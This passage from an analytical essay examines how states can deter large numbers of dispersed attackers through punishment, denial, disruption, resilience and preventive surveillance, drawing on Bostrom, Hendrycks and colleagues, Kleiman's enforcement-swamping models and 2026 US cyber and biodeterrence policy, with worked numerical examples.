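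The test case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. It had opened its camps to foreign fighters and cooperated with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian terrorist group. In 2000 the Philippine army overran the MILF's main base, but the group kept fighting. After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to put the MILF on the American list of terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence and operational support against kidnappers.

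In 2003 the American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid if the group kept its links to Jemaah Islamiah. That warning cannot explain the MILF's promise to help, which came a year earlier. Peace talks had also begun before the attacks of 2001, and Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about whether threats advanced the talks. They are more confident that the threats changed the MILF's dealings with other groups. A promise to help is weaker evidence than arrests would be, but the later cooperation suggests that the group meant it.

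For comparison, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in a joint operation in 2002 against Abu Sayyaf, a kidnapping group in the same region. They killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived and the group moved to another island. The comparison is imperfect because Abu Sayyaf wanted ransom money more than political change. Still, it shows why a state might prefer a threat that takes few resources to a large campaign that leaves the leaders in place.

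A state that faces several groups may be unable to punish them all, and the groups may know it. Trager and Zagorcheva propose that the state promise to concentrate its punishment on whichever group proves most dangerous, which gives each group a reason to be slightly less violent than the others. This works only if the groups watch one another and expect the state to notice differences in how violent they are. A thousand unconnected people would not compete in this way, since none of them would know what the others were planning.

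Trager and Zagorcheva accept that some groups cannot be deterred, because they will take any risk and want nothing the state could grant. They put only parts of al-Qaida in this category. A threat may even make such a group more dangerous by persuading it to wait and prepare a larger attack.

### A worked example: the launderer

Some dispersed attackers still depend on a few suppliers. For example, thieves who lock a clinic's files and demand a ransom need somebody to turn it into money they can safely spend.

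The baseline attacker in the earlier example spends 20 on an attempt that has a 3% chance of gaining him 1,000. Suppose the ransom is 1,250 and a laundering service keeps a fifth of it. If 1,000 such attackers make one attempt each in a year, 30 succeed and the service earns 7,500. Running it costs 2,500, so the owner makes 5,000. If the state catches him, he loses assets and years of freedom worth 50,000 to him in total. He will therefore close the service if he thinks the chance of being caught in a given year is above 10%. To deter the attackers directly, the state would have to convince them that it could punish 200 of them a year.

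Closing one service achieves little if the thieves can use another, though a new owner will charge more for the risk. The thieves will keep attacking until the fee reaches about 47% of the ransom, which leaves them 667 per success and no profit on average. At that fee, a service that handles all 30 ransoms makes 15,000 a year after costs. A new owner would have to expect a 30% yearly chance of arrest to stay out. That is much harder to achieve than 10%, but the state has to find only a handful of owners instead of 200 thieves.

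The thieves face no greater risk of punishment than before, but they attack less because the benefit, B in the attacker's formula, has fallen. The state punishes the launderer, which deters the thieves by denial, much as in Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hacked computers liable. Investigators don't need to know who carried out any particular attack, since they can follow the money to the service. The method has no effect on someone who wants to wipe the clinic's records, because he has nothing to launder.

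### Safe havens and bystanders

The launderer may live in a country whose government will not arrest him, and the United States now threatens such governments. In the White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), an executive order of 6 March 2026, President Trump told the Secretary of State to impose consequences on countries that tolerate such crimes. These may include cuts to foreign aid, sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties and the expulsion of complicit officials. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), American diplomats will demand that these governments act against the criminals on their soil. The Attorney General also has to recommend a programme for returning seized money to the victims, so punishment can sometimes repair part of the damage.

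A government that shelters criminals may not give in to pressure, because it may profit from them or be too weak to control them. If it is already under heavy sanctions, more may not deter it, and it needs to believe that complying would bring relief. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that strong states can usually deter sponsors of very large attacks, because everybody expects retaliation to match the damage. By the same reasoning, a government may safely ignore a gang whose individual thefts are small. The United States can respond by penalising a haven for the total stolen from there, but it then has to establish where most of the thefts came from.

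Punishing intermediaries can also harm innocent people. Trade penalties fall on workers who had no part in the hacking. A bank that fears prosecution may turn away honest customers from a poor country because checking them costs more than they bring in. Military retaliation can do much more harm, and Trager and Zagorcheva warn that killing bystanders may win recruits for the terrorists. They recommend narrower responses, such as Israel's after the attack on its athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, when it assassinated two of the three surviving attackers without significant harm to others. Critics pointed out that this took a great deal of money and manpower. More precise punishment is usually more expensive, which weakens the argument that threats are cheap.

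Governments may also accuse the wrong party. In their introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Paxton and Yassif (2024) cite a study which found that 18 of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915 had probably never had a programme. However, a state would need stronger evidence than suspicion before punishing anyone.

### American policy in 2026

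The executive order accompanied a new national strategy, the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). Its first pillar, "Shape Adversary Behavior", promises to "create real risk for adversaries" and to "deny financial exit and safe haven" to criminals, as in the launderer example. The White House says the United States has already seized $15 billion from online scammers and will not limit its responses to cyberspace. The strategy also promises better protection for government networks, power grids and hospitals, so the policy combines punishment with denial. It includes disruption too, since officials want to defeat attackers before they break in and to give private companies incentives to help.

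The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy*, notes that all six pillars mirror earlier government policy. BISI, in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, sees a gap between the strategy's ambitions and its means. It warns that staff losses at CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, and the delay of a law on reporting attacks could weaken basic protection. The delay could also weaken punishment, because investigators cannot trace attacks they don't know about.

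Six days after the White House published the strategy, Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary at the US Department of War, presented a plan for deterring biological attacks. Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, describes its three pillars. Two cover preparation and keeping dangerous expertise out of hostile hands. The other, "Attribute & Hold Accountable", relies on AI and cooperation between agencies to remove the anonymity of "state and non-state actors". Kadlec warned that people who use biological weapons "will regret their choice". DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, defend the broader approach, arguing that denial alone is insufficient, partly because a weapons programme can be hidden inside legitimate research.

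The threat of punishment is easier to understand when the attacker is a government, which has territory, trade and armed forces and has to live with the consequences of its choice. Much of the current interest in deterrence concerns governments. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security needed most. A national deterrence strategy came first in importance, and its purpose was to stop states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems.

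In Paxton's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane reach a different conclusion about smaller attackers. They want to discourage governments by making violations easier to detect, trace and penalise. They think the most effective way to stop non-state attackers is to deny them the necessary materials and expertise, because such people may have apocalyptic aims and do not usually weigh gains and losses as governments do. Trager and Zagorcheva would answer that few groups are so extreme, though just one could cause a catastrophe with a weapon that spreads by itself. Punishment is still needed when materials are restricted. A company that sells synthetic DNA may lose sales by checking its customers, and the threat of a fine or a lost licence gives it a reason to check them anyway.

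## The case for acting earlier or recovering faster

Restricting dangerous materials can stop people who would ignore both the threat of prison and a high risk of failure. Several writers have built strategies on measures like this because they think denial and punishment are not enough once many people can attack. Some want governments to keep the means of attack scarce or break up preparations. Others want societies to recover so quickly that an attack achieves little. They present these strategies as going beyond traditional deterrence, although most fit the broad sense of denial.

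### One person in a million

The most drastic proposal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), he compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

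In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his main example, Bostrom supposes that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have collected all the glass and batteries. He expects that people would have destroyed many cities, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

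In this scenario, hundreds of bombers together could end civilisation, though no single one could. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause such destruction even at great cost to themselves, a group he calls the apocalyptic residual. Because these people can't be deterred, he considers deterrence inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

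Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments gain far greater powers to prevent it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making such dangers more likely and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

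Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers would remove only 5 or 10% of the risk, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to cause devastation. The number might be one, ten or several thousand, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. If 8,000 people are willing, or one in a million of 8 billion, the risk is proportional to the base-10 logarithm of 8,000, about 3.9. Halving their number lowers this to 3.6, a reduction of about 8%. If only eight of them could get the means, it would fall to 0.9, which removes more than three-quarters of the risk. To make a large difference, a measure has to cut the number of capable attackers a hundredfold or more, as the difficulty of making bomb fuel has done for nuclear weapons.

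Bostrom sees preventive policing as the one general remedy against such people where nobody can keep the means scarce. States would watch everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing mass destruction. He imagines people wearing a tag around the neck that sends video and sound to AI systems, which refer suspicious activity to human officers. He estimates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks global governance would also have to become stronger, because a deadly pathogen released in one badly policed country could kill people everywhere. He says the hypothesis counts in favour of these steps, but he doesn't judge whether the world should take them overall.

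Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms. If it picked out 99% of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly picked out one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. In Bostrom's scheme, an officer would first ask each person flagged to explain, which would clear many innocent people, though a plotter could lie. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would support locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. Staying within that ratio would mean wrongly locking up no more than about one person in 10,000.

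Bostrom also recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a principle he proposed in 2002 that resembles Buterin's programme. But he sees it mainly as a way to buy time. It does not solve the problem if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage after both technologies mature.

### Deterring states and disarming everyone else

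Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share Bostrom's worry about small groups but treat states separately. They expect states to deter one another, because a government that raced to build an AI strong enough to dominate its rivals would have to expect them to sabotage the project, first by hacking and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to the nuclear stalemate. But the rivals threaten to make the project fail, which in Snyder's terms is closer to denial than to punishment.

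Such threats influence a rival's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, can do, because these actors are less predictable. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear that AI could guide a similar group through making a far deadlier weapon.

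They doubt that defenders could keep up. A new pathogen can spread before anyone has developed a cure. Power grids and waterworks may run on unpatched software for years or even decades, because operators cannot interrupt service or because the developer has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to protect. They would let technologies that favour defence spread freely and restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. Buterin also wants to favour defensive technologies, so they differ from him mainly over how often defence can win.

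Under these restrictions, governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track where the chips go, and chips could disable themselves if moved to an unauthorized country. AI companies would guard their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, well enough to keep out terrorists, though not the most capable states. AI services would refuse dangerous requests and check who their customers are before helping with sensitive work such as virology.

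These restrictions need punishment to back them. Chip smugglers would face fines and criminal charges, and the law would presume that a developer was partly responsible if somebody used its AI to cause great harm. As with Buterin's liability proposals, the state would threaten identifiable companies to keep the means of attack from people it cannot find.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. This supports their claim that a group with few chips will not have the best AI, but the group could still have a dangerous one, because computing gets cheaper and a weaker model may be dangerous enough. By Buterin's rule of thumb, a laptop can do in five years what a supercomputer does today, so the comparison with uranium could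 soon fail. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international ban on releasing models as capable as expert virologists. They concede that their approach is "not a permanent solution", but value it for giving governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### Disruption and constant contest

Keeping the means scarce affects every buyer, whereas disruption targets particular attackers. DiEuliis and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, want more disruption of biological weapons because they think defence reacts too late. A detection system may miss a new agent, and medicines take time to develop, make and distribute. They add that gene editing and related tools are reaching small states, groups and even skilled individuals, so the number and variety of threats will outgrow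 what defensive systems can manage alone. They therefore want governments to delay or block weapons programmes, for example by intercepting materials or attacking the researchers' computers, and to wear down adversaries' abilities over time by limiting access to special reagents, laboratory equipment and foreign expertise.

Most of these remedies are better suited to governments than to the skilled individual who makes the problem new. Sanctions on research institutes, visa controls and scrutiny of joint ventures can hurt a government with a suspected programme. Someone working alone in a rented laboratory has no joint ventures to scrutinise, and the authorities do not know whose visa to refuse. Only the limits on reagents and equipment are likely to affect that person. DiEuliis and Giordano also warn that pressure may drive attackers further into hiding and obstruct useful research. Driving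 attackers into hiding does the most damage when the state's main difficulty is finding them.

In computer security, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett rejected deterrence more completely in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). They argued that American strategy did not fit computer networks, because a deterrent threat is meant to keep an opponent away, while networks keep rivals in constant contact. They therefore wanted the United States to operate continuously against its rivals online, without waiting for an attack that would justify retaliation.

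Emily Goldman joined them to write *Cyber Persistence Theory*, which explains why threats fit so poorly. States mostly use networks to exploit one another's weaknesses, and seldom to coerce one another. The typical result is a fait accompli, a gain the intruder makes before the victim can respond. Security then depends on keeping the initiative, by closing one's own weaknesses and using the opponent's before the opponent does the same. A War on the Rocks reviewer, in *When the world's at stake*, finds the argument persuasive because American threats of nuclear or conventional force are out of proportion to the harm that most cyber operations do. Both sides know that a government is unlikely to bomb another over stolen files.

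Constant contest does not remove the need for defence. *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) called the Biden administration's efforts to improve defence essential but not sufficient to stop the United States losing ground. A supporter of the paper's approach, writing in The Cipher Brief, counts resilience and ordinary defence as parts of the contest.

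The theory is about states and is hard to extend to large numbers of unknown people. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett think rivals may reach some stability through tacit bargaining, as each learns what the other will tolerate. Thousands of strangers who may each attack only once have no such relationship with a government.

Disrupting groups one at a time also takes a lot of work. Suppose that ten government teams can each break up one criminal group's operations every month, and that a group needs six months to rebuild. The teams can then keep 60 groups out of action at any time. That would be all of them if there were 60 groups, but if there were 600, nine in ten would still be operating. A team that finds a software flaw all the groups exploit, and gets the maker to repair it, takes that method away from all 600. The repair is a shared defence, so a team doing this work is practising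 denial.

### Making a successful attack matter less

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) say in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard Belfer Center report, that denial and punishment are "increasingly insufficient" against biological attack. In their view, governments developed deterrence for fields in which attribution is clear, control is centralised and few actors can enter. Biology is losing those conditions as AI and cheaper DNA synthesis make its tools more widely available. Pathogens multiply on their own, while defences against them are scattered, expensive and slow to respond.

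Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose deterrence by resilience, which means limiting the effects of an attack and recovering so well that attackers doubt it will succeed, spread or bring any strategic benefit. They expect this to make attacks less attractive even when nobody can establish who was responsible.

If an attacker wants to cause damage, faster treatment and recovery can deter him in the same way as denial, by lowering his average return. The baseline attacker has a 3% chance of gaining 1,000 and pays 20 for the attempt. If faster treatment and recovery reduce the damage by a third, his gain from a success falls to 667 and his average return falls to 20, which only covers what he pays. Cutting his chance of success from 3% to 2% would have the same effect, because his average return is the chance of success, p, multiplied by the gain, B.

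Resilience of this kind is therefore a form of denial, since it lowers the attacker's expected gain. It also fits Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' definition of denial, which covers preventing an adversary from obtaining capabilities or achieving its objectives. An attacker who tries to cripple a country and fails has not achieved his objective. Beyond recovery, their programme includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which withholds the means of attack, and better methods of tracing an outbreak to its source, which would help a state punish the attacker.

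Even so, resilience has advantages that other forms of denial often lack. It helps against unintended harm. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite figures of at least 7 million reported deaths from Covid-19 and about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. A unit that traces poisoners is little use against a natural disease, but a system that shortens pandemics is worth having even if no one ever attacks. Resilience also helps when deterrence fails, because a country that can treat victims quickly will lose fewer of them.

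Resilience mainly deters governments and organised groups, because they are the attackers most likely to seek the strategic benefit that a quick recovery would deny them. Someone who wants to frighten people, take revenge on a particular clinic or become famous may succeed before recovery begins. Attackers also have to believe that recovery will be quick, and Covid-19 gave them reason to think the opposite by revealing how fragile public health systems were. A much better response to the next natural outbreak would be convincing evidence, but no government can stage an outbreak to demonstrate its resilience.

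### How much of the dispute is about words

Disagreements over cyberattacks are also partly about what "deterrence" means. When Fischerkeller and Harknett reject deterrence, they mainly mean threats of force. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, uses the word more broadly, to include defence, entanglement (ties that mean an attack would hurt the attacker too) and taboos against certain kinds of attack. He argues that uncertainty about who attacked does not greatly hinder any of these, though he accepts that governments cannot deter every cyberattack. Someone who agrees with Nye could therefore accept most of what Fischerkeller and Harknett say about threats of force and still think that deterrence sometimes works.

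The strategies do differ in what they do to an attacker and in whom the authorities have to watch.

| Strategy | Effect on the attacker | Effect on an undeterrable attacker | Whom the authorities must watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the means scarce | Raises c, or puts an attack out of reach | Stops him if he cannot get the means elsewhere | Sellers and large buyers |
| Preventive policing | Lowers p | Stops him if the police notice in time | Everyone |
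| Disruption and constant contest | Lowers p and raises c | Stops or delays him if the authorities have found him | Suspects and known groups |
| Resilience | Lowers B if he wants to cause damage | Limits the harm he does | Hardly anyone |

A government can use all of these at once, because they reduce different factors in the expected harm. The expected harm is the number of people with the means to attack, times the share of them who attack, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage when it does. Halving any one of the four numbers halves the expected harm, and halving all of them reduces it to a sixteenth. In practice, a government has to decide which of them it can reduce with the least spending and the least loss of freedom.

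Resilience helps very little, however, if a single success would be a catastrophe from which no country could recover. Halving the number of attackers is not enough in that case either. In the earlier example of 100 undeterrable attackers, each with a 3% chance of success, the police would have to stop 299 of every 300 attempts to bring the chance of even one success down to about 1%. This is why Bostrom asks for extremely reliable policing, which requires extensive surveillance. His argument depends on whether weapons of this sort are coming, and on whether any milder measure could keep them rare.

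### Surveillance and central power

Buterin would object that an authority strong enough to stop every attacker could itself become the greatest danger. Bostrom concedes that the surveillance involved could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a captured world government might never allow a change of course. But he argues that good design might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, and that the risk could be worth accepting if the alternative was the destruction of civilisation.

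Bostrom's design is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed, with identifying details removed where possible. A missing signature would stop the surveillance, whereas in Buterin's plan for a pause in computing it would stop the machines. An attacker who needed only a day to prepare could therefore succeed while the bodies argued. If they gave permission in advance to avoid this, they would have less control over how a government used the system afterwards. Bostrom acknowledges that the chances of achieving such a design in practice need further study.

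Bostrom also replies that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused until they needed them, since building it would take many years and someone might publish a dangerous discovery with only hours or days of warning. He even suggests that a careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it replaced a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. This is possible, but it depends on later governments being careful too. A government that wanted to use the system against its opponents would already have the cameras and software.

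Milder strategies also need central power, though they direct it at fewer people. Licensing chips mainly affects manufacturers, dealers and the owners of data centres. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want federal rules for advanced AI models and automated laboratories, but their nationwide monitoring system would look for pathogens, for instance in wastewater, rather than follow individuals. Bostrom himself suggests it may be prudent to start with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of key equipment. He warns that these would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

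## How the cost of punishment grows with the number of attackers

A state's investigators, courts and prisons can identify and punish only a limited number of attackers in a given period. This limit is the state's punishment capacity, K. If A attacks take place in that period, the average chance that an attack leads to punishment is at most K/A. If attacks double and capacity stays the same, this maximum halves.

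When enforcement capacity is fixed, each offender's risk of punishment falls as the number of offenders grows. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, called this "enforcement swamping" and compared it in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005) to the safety prey animals find in numbers. He imagined 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 ticket by parking in spaces meant for shoppers. The only ticket-writer can write 100 tickets a day. If all 1,000 park illegally, each has a 10% chance of a ticket and an expected loss of $3, so nobody has a reason to pay the $10. If only 200 do, the chance is 50% and the expected loss is $15, so they would be better off paying. At 300 illegal parkers, the expected loss equals the $10 fee. The same fine and ticket-writer could therefore leave the shoppers' spaces full of commuters every day or free of them.

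Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, made this into a general theory. They argued that a group of potential offenders can settle at a high rate of offending or a low one, and that a higher chance of punishment can "tip" the group from the high rate to the low one. The state may then punish fewer people than before.

### Fifty attacks a year

The baseline attacker from the earlier examples gains 10 on average if nobody punishes him, and punishment would reduce his payoff by 50, so he gives up once the risk of punishment reaches 20%. Suppose the state can punish ten attackers a year. If there are 40 attacks, the risk is 25% and an attacker loses 2.5 on average. If there are 100, the risk is 10% and he gains 5. The risk is exactly 20% at 50 attacks a year. Below that number, people have a reason to stop, which makes attacking riskier for those who continue, while above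 it more people have a reason to join in, which makes attacking safer.

The number of potential attackers does not affect the tipping point, but it does affect how much capacity the state needs to end a wave of attacks. Once 100 people are all attacking, the state needs a capacity of slightly over 20 to make them stop. For 1,000, it needs slightly over 200, or twenty times what it has.

A state that builds up its capacity to punish but stops just short of the level that deters wastes most of the money. If it can punish 190 of the 1,000 attackers, each faces a 19% risk and still comes out ahead, so all 1,000 continue. At the 20,000 units per prosecution assumed earlier for the clinics, the state pays 3.8 million units a year and prevents nothing. With a capacity of 201, it would deter all of them and have nobody to prosecute. Kleiman similarly argues that stricter enforcement against a single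 rational offender is "futile and expensive" until it reaches the level that works, after which it costs almost nothing apart from the monitoring.

He adds that the change is more gradual when attackers' gains differ. Suppose the gains of the 1,000 would-be attackers are spread evenly between 0 and 20, so the average is still 10. With a capacity of ten, the tipping point falls from 50 attacks to about 26, because the people with the most to gain keep attacking at a risk that would stop the baseline attacker. But ending a wave of attacks takes a capacity of about 100 instead of 200. With each increase in capacity, some people with less to gain stop, which raises the risk for everyone still attacking.

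### Attackers who use up the capacity

Kleiman and Kilmer's result holds only if potential offenders are "sufficiently deterrable". Some are not, and the state has to use part of its capacity to punish them. Suppose that 1% of would-be attackers are undeterrable and that each attacks once a year. With 1,000 would-be attackers, the undeterrable ones make ten attacks, well below the tipping point of 50, so the other 990 can still be deterred. With 5,000, the undeterrable ones make 50 attacks. The number of attacks can then no longer stay low, because anyone else considering an attack faces a risk of punishment below 20%.

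| Would-be attackers | Attacks by the undeterrable 1% | Capacity needed to keep the others from attacking | Capacity needed to stop the others once everyone attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20,000 |

The capacity a state needs to prevent a wave of attacks and the capacity it needs to end one both grow in proportion to the number of would-be attackers, but prevention takes a hundredth as much. A state that expects the means of attack to spread therefore has a strong reason to build up its capacity beforehand.

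Cheaper tools make this harder because they let more people attack and also lower the cost of each attempt. In the earlier table, the attacker whose costs fall from 20 to 5 is deterred only when the risk of punishment reaches 50%. Ten punishments a year then deter such attackers only while there are fewer than 20 attacks a year, and in a population of 2,000 the undeterrable 1% already make that many.

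Prison improves these figures somewhat, but only if the undeterrable people attack repeatedly. With three-year sentences and ten convictions a year, 30 of the 50 would be in prison at any time. The other 20 would make 20 attacks, and the risk for anyone else would be well above 20%.

### Choosing whom to punish first

Kleiman and Kilmer also proposed a way to end a wave of offending without raising capacity. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, illustrates the idea with two people, Al and Bob, who can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one of them each round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, less than the $10 cost of obeying. Al moves first and knows that Bob will do the same, so both break the rule.

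Suppose the authorities announce that if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al is now certain to be punished if he breaks the rule, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender if he broke it, so he obeys too, and the authorities punish nobody. The argument extends to a list of any number of people, each of whom obeys because everyone ahead of him has obeyed. Kleiman compared it to the story of a Texas Ranger with one bullet left, who stops a mob by threatening to shoot the first man to step forward.

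This requires everyone to know the plan and reason perfectly. Kleiman and Kilmer therefore also ran simulations in which people know neither the authorities' strategy nor what others have done. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016), a paper with funding from the tobacco company Altria, describes these simulations in detail. Each person starts with a guess about the chance of punishment and revises it after each of his own offences. Someone who starts at 20%, as firmly as if he had seen five cases, will lower his guess to 4% after 20 unpunished offences.

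When the authorities chose at random which offenders to punish, people who first guessed that the risk of punishment was low ended up always offending, and people who guessed it was high always obeyed. Adding a second punishment, even temporarily, could move the offenders to obeying. They kept obeying after the authorities withdrew it, because people who don't offend never find out that the risk has fallen. Hackers who share information online probably would find out. Punishing people in a fixed order of priority also ended the offending, with fewer punishments than choosing at random.

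Prieger and colleagues point out that the model assumes detection takes no resources. The more resources it takes to detect offences compared with punishing them, the less the authorities gain by concentrating on a few people. This is a serious limit with dispersed attackers, because finding them usually takes more resources than punishing them. Suppose investigators who devote all their time to one attack have only a 15% chance of tracing it. Then even the person at the top of the list faces less than the 20% risk that would deter him, so he attacks, and the people below him have no reason to hold back.

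The state also can't list names when it doesn't know who the attackers are. But the Ranger doesn't need to know anybody's name, only to see who moves first. A state could instead rank kinds of attack, and announce that for now it will pursue only attacks on clinics. If 45 people want to attack clinics, ten punishments give each of them a 22% risk, which is enough to deter them. The state can then add schools, and so on, until a capacity of ten could deter all 1,000 would-be attackers. But each group contains some undeterrable people who keep attacking, so each new group has to be smaller than the last, and the process ends at 5,000 people. The method also fails if people who wanted to attack clinics attack offices instead.

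The authorities can use a simpler form of concentration when inspections are limited. Prieger and colleagues give the example of shops that can each make $300 a week by selling smuggled cigarettes. The fine is $2,000 and inspectors can check a tenth of the shops each week, so the expected fine is $200 and every shop breaks the law. If the inspectors announce that they will check only shops in a chosen half, the expected fine for that half rises to $400 and those shops obey. Because every shop has an address, the inspectors can choose which shops to target, and with the right number they can get two-thirds of all the shops to comply.

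Kleiman's examples of success also involve people the authorities already knew. One is HOPE, a Hawaiian probation programme, and the other is a crackdown on drug dealers in the American town of High Point. These examples suggest that a state could use the method against known hacking groups, but not that it would work against attackers it does not already know.

### Why heavier penalties cannot fill the gap

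The attacker's formula suggests that a state could make up for a falling chance of punishment with a heavier penalty. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its modern form in 1968, when he treated crime as a rational choice. Prieger and colleagues explain that investigations are expensive and a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one, so the cheapest policy is to catch few people and fine them very heavily. The best fine equals the harm done divided by the probability of punishment, so a crime that does 100 units of harm and is punished one time in a hundred should carry a fine of 10,000 units.

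In the running example, the required penalty grows in proportion to the number of attacks. With 1,000 attacks and ten punishments, the risk is 1%, so the penalty has to exceed 1,000 to cancel a gain of 10. With 100,000 attacks, it has to exceed 100,000. If an attacker counts a year in prison as a loss of 50, these penalties equal 20 years and 2,000 years.

The penalty in Becker's formula cannot be raised without limit. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, and imprisonment, which the state can use when he has little money, cannot take more than the rest of his life. The formula also gives a year in prison two decades from now its full weight, but Kleiman thinks many offenders are too impulsive and short-sighted to see it that way. Suppose an attacker gives each further year of a sentence 20% less weight than the year before. A 20-year sentence then feels to him like about five years,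 and no sentence, however long, feels like more than five. The heaviest possible penalty amounts to a loss of 250 for him, so he stops only if the risk of punishment is above 4%. With ten punishments a year, no prison sentence will deter him once there are more than 250 attacks a year.

Longer sentences also fill prison places for longer. A prison with 100 places can take in 100 people a year for one year each, or ten people a year for ten years each. If the state is limited by prison places, making sentences ten times longer divides the chance of punishment by ten. Long, rare sentences would deter a patient attacker just as much as short, frequent ones, but would deter an impatient attacker less.

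Attackers also respond to the risk they perceive, as Tyler (2024) explains in *Perceptual Deterrence*. When one attack in 1,000 leads to punishment, most attackers will never meet anyone who has been punished. Kleiman notes that people tend to undervalue small risks of large disasters, and heavy but rare punishments are such risks. He therefore expects quick and predictable punishment to usually deter more than the same total amount handed out slowly and at random. Whether or not field studies of crime support this, the arithmetic alone rules out harsher punishment as a remedy for large numbers of attackers.

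### Hiding among the other suspects

Kleiman and Kilmer's offenders protect one another by keeping the police busy. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that attackers can also protect one another by being plausible suspects. In the model, one defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a clue that may lead her to miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where none took place. She wants to punish the guilty party but loses by punishing an innocent one, so she retaliates only when she is sure enough.

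If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more and the others less after any attack. The others are then less likely to be punished, so they attack more often. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony with a cyberattack sent through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a likely suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures.

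This model has only one stable outcome. If every attacker doubles his attacks, each is as suspect as before relative to the others, so the defender is no less willing to punish any of them. The defender also never runs out of capacity to punish. A state that faces many hackers, however, cannot pursue every case, and it has many suspects in each.

The attackers in the paper are mostly governments, but one example shows what happens when private individuals can attack too. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action in Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered intruders in military computer networks. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

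Identifying the culprit gets harder as the number of people capable of an attack grows. Suppose an intruder's tools, working hours and language would match one innocent person in 10,000. If 1,000 people could have made the attack, a person who matches is probably the culprit. If a million people could have made it, about 100 innocent people match as well, so each suspect has only a 1% chance of being guilty, and investigators need much better evidence to punish anyone. The cost of punishment therefore rises as the means of attack spread, because there are more cases and each case takes more work.

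### When better evidence weakens deterrence

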